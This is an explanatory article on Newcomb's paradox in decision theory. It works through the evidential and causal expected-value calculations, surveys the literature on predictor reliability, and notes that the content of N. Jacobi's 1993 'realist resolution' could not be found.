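# N. Jacobi's Realist Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox (1993)

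## What is Newcomb's problem, and why does the predictor's reliability matter?

Newcomb's problem, or Newcomb's paradox, is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A person faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the person's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. The predictor is very reliable, and the person knows all these facts. Philosophers have argued about the right choice for more than fifty years. Many have tried to dissolve the puzzle, including N. Jacobi in "Newcomb's Paradox: A Realist Resolution", published in *Theory and Decision* in 1993.

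There are four possible results:

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Person takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Person takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The $0 and the $1,001,000 arise only when the predictor gets it wrong.

### Where the problem comes from

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960 while thinking about the prisoner's dilemma, according to *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* (2026), a French chapter on the paradox's history. In that game, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both keep silent than if they both betray. Newcomb never published his puzzle, but the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend, the physicist Martin Kruskal, and introduced it to philosophers in his 1969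 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Martin Gardner brought it to a far larger audience in his "Mathematical Games" column in Scientific American, in July 1973 and March 1974. Newcomb himself would have taken one box because he saw no sense in fighting a godlike being, according to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010). Benford had written several papers with Newcomb.

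Gardner gave most of his second column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick, who had read more than 650 pages of readers' letters. In Nozick's restatement of the problem, the predictor is a "Being" who has already correctly predicted many choices, both the chooser's and other people's. Nozick suggests imagining a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brain states to test a theory of human psychology. If the Being expects someone to leave the choice to a random event, such as a coin toss, it leaves the second box empty. This rule keeps people from defeating the prediction by tossing a coin, since nobody could forecast a fair coin more than half the time.

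In Nozick's problem, the chooser has "enormous confidence" in the Being and thinks its forecast is almost certainly right, which leaves room for error. Wolpert and Benford explain that this matters because some philosophers think a perfect predictor would amount to a time machine. These philosophers argue that a future choice that perfectly determined a present forecast would be causing something in its own past. A highly accurate but imperfect predictor does not need backward causation, which Nozick framed the problem to exclude. When the person chooses, the million is already in the box or it is not, and nothing the person does now can change that.

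### What "reliable" can mean

"The predictor is right 90 percent of the time" is ambiguous. It could refer to overall accuracy, the share of all the predictor's forecasts that came true, or to conditional reliability, the probability that a forecast is right given a particular choice. Conditional reliability is measured separately for people who one-box and people who two-box, and the two values can differ. A predictor with high overall accuracy may therefore do badly with whichever kind of chooser is rare.

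The usual calculations require conditional probabilities. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright replace Nozick's "enormous confidence" with a history of being correct 90 percent of the time, which they treat as a 0.9 probability that the predictor forecast one box given that the person takes one box. They admit in a footnote that this is a convention. The philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975 that being correct 90 percent of the time could just as naturally mean a 0.9 probability that the person takes one box given that the predictor forecast it, and that this second probability does not entail the first.

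These numbers don't show how the predictor succeeds. The most familiar explanation is a common cause, an earlier fact such as the chooser's disposition that produces both the prediction and the choice. In Nozick's example, an extraterrestrial student predicts a person's choice from their brain state, and the same brain state later leads the person to make that choice. The prediction and the choice then match nearly every time, although neither influences the other.

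### The calculation that favours one box

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the highest expected value. An act's expected value is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability conditional on the act. A chooser who follows EDT therefore considers, for each act, how likely the million would be if they learned that they had performed that act.

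Suppose the conditional reliability is 90 percent for both choices. A one-boxer then has a 0.9 chance of the million and a 0.1 chance of nothing:

0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

A two-boxer gets the large prize only if the predictor erred:

0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing comes out ahead by $799,000. To find how bad a predictor would have to be before the verdict changed, write *r* for the conditional reliability. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000*r*. Two-boxing is worth $1,000*r* + $1,001,000(1 − *r*), which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*r*. The two are equal when 2,000,000*r* = 1,001,000, so that

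*r* = 0.5005

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. Many of Gardner's readers who worked this out thought it settled the problem. Nozick remarked that they had treated every extra dollar as equally valuable; the threshold would be different for someone who valued the first thousand far more than the rest.

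The threshold is so low because the visible prize is much smaller than the hidden one. With *K* dollars in the transparent box and a possible *M* dollars in the opaque one, the threshold is *r* = ½ + *K*/(2*M*). If the visible sum were $900,000, the predictor would have to be more than 95 percent reliable before EDT favoured one-boxing. These thresholds assume that the predictor is equally reliable for both kinds of chooser. If its reliability is *a* for one-boxers and *b* for two-boxers, then with the original prizes one-boxing has the higher expected value only when *a* + *b* is greater than 1.001. A predictor that forecast two-boxing for everybody would have *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so it would not meet this condition even if most of its forecasts were correct.

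### The calculation that favours both boxes

The rival argument, for taking both boxes, appeals to dominance, the principle that an act is better if it gives more in every state of the world that the act cannot affect. If the million is in the opaque box, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If the box is empty, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. Two-boxing therefore yields $1,000 more in either case.

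Causal decision theory (CDT) arrives at the same answer by way of expected values. It is the rule that one should choose the act whose expected causal effects are best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces one way of putting this into numbers to a letter that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972. Stalnaker proposed dropping the probability of a one-box forecast *given* one-boxing, and using instead the probability that *if* the person were to take one box, the forecast would have been one-boxing. The act does not cause the forecast, so this is simply the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing. The same goes for two-boxing. Both acts therefore get the same probability that the million is present. Call it *q*:

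One-boxing: $1,000,000*q*

Two-boxing: $1,001,000*q* + $1,000(1 − *q*) = $1,000,000*q* + $1,000

The predictor's reliability can affect the size of *q*, but two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is. Suppose a chooser is 80 percent sure of ending up with one box and thinks the predictor is 90 percent reliable for both choices. Then *q* is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74, so one-boxing is worth $740,000 and two-boxing $741,000. If the chooser were instead 90 percent sure of two-boxing, *q* would fall to 0.18 and the values to $180,000 and $181,000.

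Many of Gardner's readers took the dominance argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that this was too simple, because a person who accepts the argument fully expects to find the opaque box empty and leave with $1,000, but still thinks it best to take both boxes.

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing but offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle on which the standard argument for it rests. Their own defense links rational choice to guidance and to the maximization of actual value.

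### Why the two answers make a paradox

Set side by side, the calculations treat the predictor's skill in completely different ways:

| Conditional reliability (both choices) | EDT: one-boxing | EDT: two-boxing | CDT: two-boxing's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | $1,000 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $51,000 | $1,000 |
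| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor's reliability determines which choice EDT recommends, but CDT recommends taking both boxes regardless. At 50 percent reliability, the forecast carries no information about the choice, so EDT also recommends taking both. Above 50.05 percent, EDT recommends taking only the opaque box.

Neither calculation contains an error. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the disagreement to a requirement both theories share, that the "states" in a decision table should be independent of the acts. Its example is a student who reasons that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that not studying is more fun in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. She is mistaken because studying changes her chance of passing. The two theories interpret "independent" differently. EDT requires probabilistic independence, meaning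 that learning which act one performs must not alter the probability of the state, while CDT requires causal independence, meaning that the act must not influence the state. In ordinary cases like the student's, both requirements rule out the same table.

Schmidtz and Wright draw up two payoff tables for Newcomb's problem, one with columns for what the predictor forecast, as above, and one with columns for whether the forecast was correct. Two-boxing dominates in the first table. Neither act dominates in the second, where one-boxing pays $1,000,000 if the predictor is correct and nothing if not, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if the predictor is correct and $1,001,000 if not. The forecast is causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent of it. The correctness of the forecast is probabilistically independent of the choice, because a 90 percent reliable predictor is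 equally likely to be correct whichever act one performs. But it is not causally independent, because once the forecast exists, the person's act makes it correct or mistaken. Each camp can therefore accuse the other of repeating the student's error.

Nozick thought causal influence was what mattered, and he argued for this with a case in which one gene causes both a disease and a tendency toward scholarly behaviour. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S had the gene and died of the disease, which is painful and strikes in one's middle thirties. T had neither the gene nor the tendency. The man somewhat prefers an academic career to professional baseball, but he chooses baseball because he reasons that choosing academia would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The choice changes the man's estimate of who his father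 is, but it cannot change who his father is. On Nozick's view, the choice in Newcomb's problem likewise cannot change whether the million is in the box.

The analogy has force, but Nozick warned against relying on it too heavily, because whatever makes one case clear and the other difficult might also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who offers a parallel should therefore explain why Newcomb's case seems so much less obvious. Nozick asked the same of readers who compared the problem to a game in which the human moves first and openly.

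Nozick noticed early on that people found the answer obvious and yet "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem". But of the first 148 letters from Gardner's readers that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, while most of the rest rejected the problem's conditions as impossible or inconsistent. Professional philosophers lean towards two boxes. In a 2020 survey described in Bourget and Chalmers's *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed the questionnaire. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.0 percent of the 1,071 who answered this question favoured two boxes and 31.2 percent favoured one, with most of the others choosing some form of "other". The remaining 714 skipped the question or were not familiar enough with the problem to answer. Decision theorists are much less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey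 Results*, a breakdown of the same data, reports that 73 percent of the 48 who answered favoured two boxes and 21 percent favoured one.

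## What did Jacobi propose in 1993, and who responded?

N. Jacobi's article is on pages 1–17 of volume 35 of *Theory and Decision*. A search found neither its text nor an abstract, nor any work that discusses it, so it is unclear what Jacobi's premises were, how the argument ran, or whether it favoured taking one box or two.

Judging from the title, Jacobi offered a resolution and called it realist, but the word could mean several things. A realist about chance holds that a figure such as the predictor's 90 percent describes the world, and not just somebody's degree of belief. A realist about causation holds much the same about causes and effects. Or the word could mean only that Jacobi preferred a predictor who might actually exist to Nozick's extraterrestrial. Papers on these subjects could reach different conclusions about which boxes to take.

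Wolpert and Benford, who cite Jacobi, discuss a two-boxer named Realist and a one-boxer named Fearful. These are their own labels for the standard positions, and they do not attribute either position to Jacobi. Realist takes both boxes because the prediction is already made and a free chooser can act independently of it. The citation and the character appear on the same page, so a reader could easily mistake Realist for a portrait of Jacobi.

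By 1993 philosophers had been arguing for about two decades over how far a chooser could rely on the predictor. It is uncertain whether Jacobi joined that argument. The only documented link is in PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, which lists Jacobi's article as citing Terence Horgan's 1981 paper "Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem".

### Can a track record justify trust in the predictor?

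Early writers on the problem cited the predictor's past successes as the reason to trust it. George Schlesinger objected in 1974 that no amount of such evidence could raise the chooser's confidence, according to the literature review in Weber's *A robust resolution of Newcomb’s paradox* (2016). Schlesinger considered free choices inherently unpredictable. He also thought that one-boxing could be read as an attempt at backward causation. To defend two-boxing, he imagined a well-meaning observer who can see into the opaque box. Whether or not the million is there, the observer will want the chooser to take both boxes, since that always yields another $1,000. This is the dominance argument from the observer's point of view.

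Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, can test Schlesinger's claim about track records. Suppose a chooser starts with odds of a million to one against the predictor being 99 percent accurate, and otherwise expects it to do no better than a coin toss. A correct forecast is 1.98 times (0.99/0.5) as likely from a skilled predictor as from a guesser, so each success multiplies the odds in favour of skill by 1.98. After 21 successes in a row, skill is the more likely explanation, and after 30 the odds are nearly 800 to 1 in its favour.

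So the claim holds only for a chooser who initially gives skill a probability of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Someone certain that free choices are unpredictable in principle might well start at zero. But the claim would then depend entirely on that certainty, and a person with the slightest doubt about it would have to accept the predictor's skill as the successes accumulated.

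A track record can still prove less than it seems to. If the 30 earlier choosers all took both boxes, a machine that left every opaque box empty would have the same perfect score. The record would then be evidence about the predictor's reliability for two-boxers, but not for one-boxers. A perfect record with a mix of one-boxers and two-boxers would rule out such a machine, but not a cheat who secretly fills the box after learning the choice. Weber builds his own solution on a possibility close to this one.

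### Does the chance of a correct forecast depend on the choice?

The usual argument for one box treats the predictor's reliability as a given number, like the prizes. Weber credits Anatol Rapoport with first pointing out the problem with this in 1975, using an argument about Bayesian updating. Weber finds related arguments in 1975 papers by James Cargile and Isaac Levi and in a 1984 paper by Ellery Eells. On his reading, all three held that the probability of a correct forecast must in principle depend on what the chooser does.

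Suppose, for example, that a predictor is right about 99 percent of two-boxers but only 50 percent of one-boxers. If one person in ten takes one box, its overall accuracy is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.99, or 94.1 percent. If nine in ten take one box, the same predictor's accuracy is 54.9 percent. Someone who knew only the first figure would badly overestimate how often it is right about one-boxers. That mistake would not change the evidential verdict here, because the two conditional reliabilities add up to 1.49, far more than the 1.001 required to favor one-boxing, but it could change the verdict if the two prizes were closer in size.

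Jordan Howard Sobel raised a similar doubt in 1988. He was replying to Paul Horwich, who had argued in 1985 that an act is worth choosing only for how likely it is to accompany desirable events, which favours taking one box. According to Weber, Sobel objected that choosers cannot be sure beforehand that they will be unable to falsify the prediction, whatever it is. This is a good reason not to assume a perfect predictor. It has less force against a merely reliable one, since Nozick's chooser only had to believe that people rarely falsify the prediction, not that they can't.

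Levi's point, that being right in 90 percent of one-box forecasts does not entail being right about 90 percent of one-boxers, is more exact. An invented example with a million choosers shows how far apart the two figures can be:

| | Took one box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast: one-boxing (100 people)** | 90 | 10 |
| **Forecast: two-boxing (999,900 people)** | 99,990 | 899,910 |

In each row, 90 percent of the forecasts came true. Yet of the 100,080 people who took one box, only 90 found the million, so the one-boxers won an average of about $899. The two-boxers each got a sure $1,000, and ten of them also found the million, so they averaged about $1,011. An evidential decision theorist who took these frequencies as the relevant probabilities would recommend taking both boxes, even though anyone would ordinarily call the predictor 90 percent reliable.

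The example has to be extreme to work. If the predictor forecast one-boxing for 1 percent of people instead of 0.01 percent, and everything else stayed the same, the average one-boxer would get about $83,000 and the average two-boxer about $2,100. The verdict changes only when forecasts of one-boxing (or, by symmetry, of two-boxing) are rarer than about one in 8,900. Levi was right that Nozick's story leaves out something the calculation needs, the probability of each forecast given each act, but with the usual prizes this omission seldom affects the answer. Most later writers simply stipulate these probabilities, and the disagreement between evidential and causal decision theory then returns.

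Peter Slezak reads Levi's complaint more broadly. In *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (2013), he describes Levi as suggesting that the predictor is merely a fiction that provides too little "extra information" to help with the decision. Slezak disagrees and maintains that the problem can be specified precisely, in a way that reveals where the perplexity comes from.

Eells was also dissatisfied with Levi's analysis. In "Newcomb's Many Solutions" (1984), he concluded that neither Levi's nor Horgan's analysis was a genuine solution, but that Henry Kyburg's was correct once suitably elaborated and modified. The paper appeared in *Theory and Decision*, which had published Levi's "Newcomb's Many Problems" and would later publish Jacobi's article.

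In his 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*, Eells had already given his own account of how choice and reliability are connected. He assumed that the predictor succeeds because of a common cause, and that this cause can influence a deliberate choice only through the chooser's beliefs and desires. A chooser who knows those beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence they provide about the forecast, so the act itself adds none, much as a barometer adds none for someone who has measured the air pressure directly. Even if the predictor is right about 90 percent of people in general, this chooser assigns the same probability to the million being present whichever act they consider. Evidential decision theory, applied to those probabilities, recommends taking both boxes.

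Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the idea that the common cause produces an urge, or tickle, which the chooser can notice before acting. If the predictor can detect something in the brain that affects the choice but that the chooser doesn't notice through introspection, the act remains evidence about the forecast, and one-boxing keeps its evidential advantage. Nozick's extraterrestrial student might be such a predictor.

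### Horgan's case for one box

Horgan, the author Jacobi is recorded as citing, approached the paradox through counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if something were the case. A chooser who is about to take one box might wonder, "What would I get if I took both?" To answer, the chooser has to imagine a situation slightly different from the actual one and decide which facts to keep the same. Causal decision theorists keep the past the same, including the contents of the opaque box.

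Horgan argued for carrying over the predictor's success instead. If the chooser were to take both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty. If the chooser were to take only the opaque box, the predictor would have foreseen that and put the million in it. This reasoning is called backtracking because it goes from a supposition about the present to a different past. It does not require the choice to cause the prediction. People backtrack in everyday talk when they say that if a punctual friend were late, something would have held the friend up.

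If the predictor's success is held fixed, only two of the four results in the payoff table remain, $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so one-boxing is better. Weber groups Horgan's paper with others from 1976 and 1978 and describes their counterarguments as "largely intuitive", which seems a little harsh because Horgan's argument rests on a theory of what conditionals mean.

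The argument's weak spot is that it doesn't settle which reading of "if I took both boxes" should guide a choice, even if English allows both. A two-boxer can grant that the backtracking statements are true and still ask why they matter, given that the money is already in place. Horgan can ask why the two-boxer's way of holding the past fixed deserves priority when people who reason that way nearly always leave with $1,000. He came to think that neither side could dislodge the other, and called his 1985 paper "Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate".

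A predictor that sometimes fails further complicates matters for Horgan. If it is right 90 percent of the time, then "if I took both boxes, the opaque one would be empty" is only probably true. Horgan's chooser therefore has to weight the backtracking conditionals by their probabilities, which again raises Levi's question of what the 90 percent is a percentage of.

Jacobi's citation of Horgan is compatible with accepting this argument, with attacking it, and with mentioning it in a footnote on the earlier literature.

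### Who has cited the article?

Jacobi's article has received little attention in later work. Wolpert and Benford cite it without comment, alongside Nozick, Gardner and Levi, as one of eleven references for a sentence that introduces the paradox as a famous riddle Newcomb stated in 1960. The revised version of Wolpert and Benford's paper, published in *Synthese* in 2013, still lists the article among its references.

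Jacobi's paper is also in the bibliography of *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), a volume of essays that the philosopher Arif Ahmed edited for Cambridge University Press. The chapters share one bibliography, so the entry doesn't show which contributor used the paper or why. The bibliography also includes Levi's 1975 paper, Eells's 1984 paper and both of Horgan's.

Some later authors who might have been expected to mention Jacobi's paper did not. Weber also proposed a resolution of Newcomb's paradox in the same journal, and his literature review runs from Nozick's essay to the 2000s. He summarizes Schlesinger, Levi, Cargile, Eells and Horgan but does not mention Jacobi. Simon Burgess's 2004 defence of two-boxing, which treats the problem as one of common cause, does not cite Jacobi either. These omissions are not evidence about the quality of Jacobi's argument, because the literature on Newcomb's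 problem is very large and most authors cite only a small part of it.

Marion Ledwig's doctoral dissertation on Newcomb's problem, written at the University of Konstanz, is a likely place to find a summary of Jacobi's reasoning, if one exists. The LessWrong forum post *Newcomb’s Problem standard positions* recommends the dissertation as a summary of much of the existing thinking on the subject.

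## If the predictor really is reliable, should one take one box or two?

Whether to take one box or two depends on why the predictor is reliable. A predictor could be right 90 percent of the time for very different reasons, so anyone who treats its reliability as a fact about the world needs to explain what produces it, whatever Jacobi meant by a realist resolution. The three predictors below are invented to illustrate this and are not a reconstruction of Jacobi's argument.

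### A predictor that always says the same thing

A machine could forecast two-boxing for everyone and so leave every opaque box empty. Every one-boxer would then get nothing and every two-boxer would get $1,000, so EDT and CDT would both recommend two-boxing. If 90 percent of people took both boxes, 90 percent of the machine's forecasts would be correct. Someone who knew only that figure might put 0.9 into the usual calculation and wrongly expect $900,000 from taking one box.

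A machine that fills every box could mislead people in the opposite direction. If 90 percent of people take one box, this machine is also right 90 percent of the time. Each one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and each two-boxer gets $1,001,000, but someone who looked only at the one-boxers could take their winnings as excellent evidence for one-boxing.

### A common cause of the forecast and the choice

If the forecast and the choice have a common cause, such as the person's disposition, and the predictor is 90 percent reliable for both choices, EDT favours taking one box because its expected payoff is $900,000, compared with $101,000 for taking two. CDT still favours taking both.

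Choosers who already know the common cause are an exception. Suppose 200 people play, half of them philosophers. The predictor asks each person only whether they are a philosopher, then predicts that the philosophers will take two boxes and everyone else will take one.

| | Took one box | Took both boxes | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 philosophers** | 10 | 90 | Empty |
| **100 others** | 90 | 10 | $1,000,000 |

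Of the 100 one-boxers, 90 found the million in the opaque box, and of the 100 two-boxers, 90 found that box empty. For someone who knows only these totals, EDT recommends taking one box. But a philosopher who knows the predictor's rule also knows that the opaque box is empty whatever they do, so EDT recommends taking both boxes and getting $1,000 instead of nothing. Non-philosophers who know the rule know that their opaque box is full, and they too should take the extra $1,000. Knowing the group "screens off" the choice from the forecast, so the choice provides no further evidence about the forecast.

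Eells's tickle defence generalizes this exception to choosers who know their own beliefs and desires. Beliefs and desires are harder to know than one's profession, and they can shift during deliberation. Critics have used mathematical models of deliberation to argue that the defence fails. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger replies that an adequate understanding of rational deliberation leads to processes for which the defence works, though he calls his proposal modest.

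### A choice that settles the contents

A predictor that cheats needs no foresight, because it can wait until the person has chosen and then secretly fill or empty the opaque box. If it gets this right 90 percent of the time, the expected values are again $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking two. Here CDT also recommends taking one box, because the choice affects what the box contains.

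In 1982 Isaac Levi described a related game he called the "pseudo Newcomb problem". A demon draws one opaque box at random from each of two urns. Of the 100 boxes in each urn, 10 in the first and 90 in the second contain a million dollars. The player can take either the box from the second urn alone or the box from the first urn plus a visible $1,000. The expected values are again $900,000 and $101,000, although nobody has predicted anything. A causal decision theorist takes the single box, because the choice determines which opaque box the player receives.

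EDT therefore treats Levi's game the same as a Newcomb problem with a 90 percent reliable predictor, while CDT distinguishes between them. Of the three predictors, only the one that relies on a common cause leads to different answers under the two theories. Much of the published argument is about whether Newcomb's predictor works this way, and what follows if it does.

### From the predictor's method to a choice

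Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, considers the standard arguments for both choices incomplete, and thinks that attempts to complete them rely on incorrect principles of rational decision making. He argues that considering how the predictor makes its prediction yields a more complete argument, which supports a form of causal decision theory.

The predictor's method can also support taking one box. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher’s paradox*, imagine a game show on which an oracle, Cassandra, interviews each contestant and forecasts the contestant's choice with 99 percent accuracy. If her record were luck, they would take both boxes, since past luck doesn't make the next forecast more likely to be right. They assume instead that her success is lawlike, and that she detects signs of the process that leads to a contestant's choice,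 even if the contestant is unaware of those signs and changes her mind several times.

On this account, the contestant's psychological make-up causes both the forecast and the choice. CDT would still recommend taking both boxes, but Viger and colleagues think it goes wrong by treating the choice as a single event at the last moment. They argue that a decision is rational only if it coheres with the person's other beliefs, desires and intentions, so they count everything from the interview to the final choice as one decision process.

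They compare this process to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it cannot affect the shot. Yet a golfer who plans to stop at impact will hit the ball badly, because the two halves of a swing depend on each other. A golfer with a sore shoulder could construct a dominance argument for stopping, since stopping spares her shoulder whether or not the ball has been well struck. But if she followed that argument, she would keep hitting bad shots.

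The analogy works well as advice about planning. A contestant who intends to take both boxes may come across differently in the interview, just as a golfer who intends to cut the swing short moves differently from the start. The analogy is less helpful to a contestant who has finished the interview and now sees the $1,000. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb’s problem and its conditional evidence*, compares her situation to the toxin puzzle, in which a person is paid for intending to drink a nonlethal toxin later, and gets the money before the time comes to drink. Burgess concludes that a reason to intend something need not be a reason to do it, since the person has a good reason to form the intention but no reason to drink once the money has arrived.

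Viger and colleagues would object that Cassandra also foresees last-minute changes of mind. A two-boxer can agree and expect to find the opaque box empty. The two sides disagree about when the decision happens. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in a 2012 defence of one-boxing, placed the decision at the time of the interview, which makes it the common cause. Viger and colleagues prefer to spread it over the whole process. On either view, the decision begins early enough to influence the forecast, and the problem starts to resemble one in which the choice determines what is in the box. Someone who thinks the decision happens only in front of the boxes has no reason to accept this description of the problem.

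In one example from Viger and colleagues, a contestant falls ill just before the show and a friend whom Cassandra never interviewed takes her place. They agree that the friend should take both boxes, because the friend's decision is independent of the forecast. But under CDT the contestant should take both boxes too, since neither she nor the friend can change what is in them.

In the other game, the million is certainly in the opaque box, but lifting the lid of the second box to get the $1,000 opens a trap door 99 percent of the time and drops the million. Viger and colleagues suspect that very few two-boxers would be tempted by the $1,000, and they consider this game much closer to Newcomb's problem than two-boxers suppose. But lifting the lid usually causes the loss of the million, so CDT also recommends leaving the $1,000, since taking it yields only $11,000 on average and leaving it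 yields a certain $1,000,000. The example would persuade a two-boxer only if taking the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem could also cause the loss of the million.

Their opening story also supports two-boxing more than they intended. The second contestant, a graduate student in philosophy, says that Cassandra's only question was about her studies. The student takes both boxes and wins $1,000. If Cassandra relied only on that answer, the student was in the same position as the philosophers in the table. The opaque box was empty whatever she chose, so she did as well as she could by taking both.

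### Do the two sides assume different games?

Wolpert and Benford argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are not disagreeing about a single game. Write *y* for the choice and *g* for the forecast. The one-boxer assumes that the predictor's method fixes the probability of each forecast given each choice, and that the person sets the probability of the choice:

P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) × P(*y*)

The two-boxer assumes that the choice is independent of the forecast:

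P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y*) × P(*g*)

In the second game, learning someone's choice reveals nothing about the forecast. The predictor's reliability for one-boxers is then the probability that it forecasts one-boxing, and its reliability for two-boxers is the probability that it forecasts two-boxing. These two probabilities add up to 1. EDT recommends one box only when the two reliabilities add up to more than 1.001, so in this game it recommends both boxes, as CDT does.

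The two games are incompatible for almost anyone, because both descriptions can be true only if the person is certain to make one particular choice. For example, if the predictor is right 90 percent of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, and a person is equally likely to make either choice, then that person takes one box in 90 percent of the cases where the predictor forecast one-boxing and in 10 percent of the cases where it forecast two-boxing. The choice is therefore not independent of the forecast.

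Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's problem seems paradoxical only because it doesn't specify which game is being played. They call the assumption of perfect prediction a "red herring", since the same clash arises with an imperfect predictor. They are right about the clash, but in the one-boxer's game, taking one box is better only if the predictions are accurate enough.

The bigger difficulty is that a causal decision theorist does not have to assume the second game. In the table of philosophers and others, choices and forecasts are strongly correlated, yet each person still gets an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. Wolpert and Benford's models contain only the choice and the forecast, and so omit the common cause that explains the correlation. Wolpert and Benford regard it as an advantage that their resolution does not need the controversial concept of causation. But a two-boxer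 can accept the one-boxer's probabilities and still deny that they are the right guide to action, and this dispute is about causation.

### What if the predictor might still interfere?

Weber makes the answer depend on a doubt about the rules. In his version, the chooser assigns a probability *p* to the possibility that the being will see the choice and then change the contents of the opaque box. If it can, it puts in $1,000,000 for a one-boxer and nothing for a two-boxer. Otherwise, the box keeps whatever amount *x* the being put there at the start. The expected payoffs are:

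One-boxing: (1 − *p*)*x* + $1,000,000*p*

Two-boxing: (1 − *p*)*x* + $1,000

The unknown amount *x* contributes equally to both options, so one-boxing is better when *p* exceeds $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.001. The calculation is entirely causal, so even someone who rejects evidential reasoning should take one box if they think there is more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that the choice can still affect the contents.

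This threshold applies to people who value every dollar equally. For someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, the threshold would be about 3.2 percent if the box started empty and about 0.05 percent if it started full.

The calculation does not depend on the being's accuracy. Weber assumes that the being knows the chooser's *p*, works out what the chooser will do, and fills the box accordingly, so it is always right, whether *p* is high or low. If people's values of *p* were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 99.9 percent of them would take one box, and even a being that knew nothing about individual people could be right 99.9 percent of the time by predicting one-boxing for everyone.

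Nozick stipulates that the contents of the boxes are already fixed. A chooser who is certain of this has a *p* of zero and, by Weber's calculation, should take both boxes, so the threshold does not settle the original dispute. The threshold may still explain why one-boxing appeals to people, since few guests on a real game show would be more than 99.9 percent sure that there was no trick.

Part of the disagreement may therefore be about what accepting the premises commits a person to. After a thousand correct forecasts, two people could both accept that the predictor is reliable but explain its success differently. One might decide that the world does not work as they had assumed, and that the choice and the contents are linked in some way they don't understand. The other might attribute the record to good psychology and remain convinced that nobody can change what is in a closed box.

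This explanation fits people who are unsure how the predictor works, but it doesn't account for disagreement among philosophers who accept the same mechanism. Burgess's 2004 paper and the one by Viger and colleagues both treat Newcomb's problem as a common-cause problem, yet Burgess defends taking two boxes and Viger and colleagues defend taking one.

### Could such a predictor exist?

Some philosophers have dismissed the set-up as physically impossible. Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, answers them with a story set in a universe governed by deterministic classical physics. Dwarfs too small for humans to detect measure the particles in a player's body precisely enough to predict the player's behaviour for the next 24 hours. Nearly a day before the player decides whether to take a visible £1,000, the dwarfs write either £1,000,000 or £0 on an invisibly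 small cheque and put it in the second box.

The dwarfs cannot reveal the amount in time because they can move human-sized objects only by nudging vast numbers of particles, which takes at least 24 hours and one minute to have a visible effect. This delay also rules out causal loops, in which a player might learn the forecast and then falsify it. Schmidt admits that he has not finished proving that such dwarfs could exist under any particular set of physical laws, and that physicists usually interpret quantum theory as indeterministic.

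Schmidt would leave the £1,000 on the table. He thinks the story allows two legitimate causal descriptions. A dwarf technician would say that an earlier arrangement of particles caused both the forecast and the choice. Most humans, he thinks, would come to say that the choice influenced what the dwarfs had written the day before. To support this, he replaces the dwarfs with robots that kill a dwarf if they predict that the player will take the £1,000. He expects a court to convict a player who knew this and took the money anyway.

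An obvious objection is that the earlier arrangement of particles is a common cause of the choice and the forecast, so the choice does not cause the forecast. Schmidt replies that in a deterministic universe, any two events have a common cause in some earlier state of the world. If that were enough to rule out causation between them, nothing would cause anything. This defeats the simplest form of the objection, but it doesn't show that the player influences the cheque. The trial doesn't show this either, since a court could condemn the player's greed without deciding whether the dwarf's death was still avoidable. The story does give a detailed picture of how a reliable predictor might work without magic. As the technician describes it, the predictor relies on a common cause, and EDT and CDT still recommend different choices in that case.

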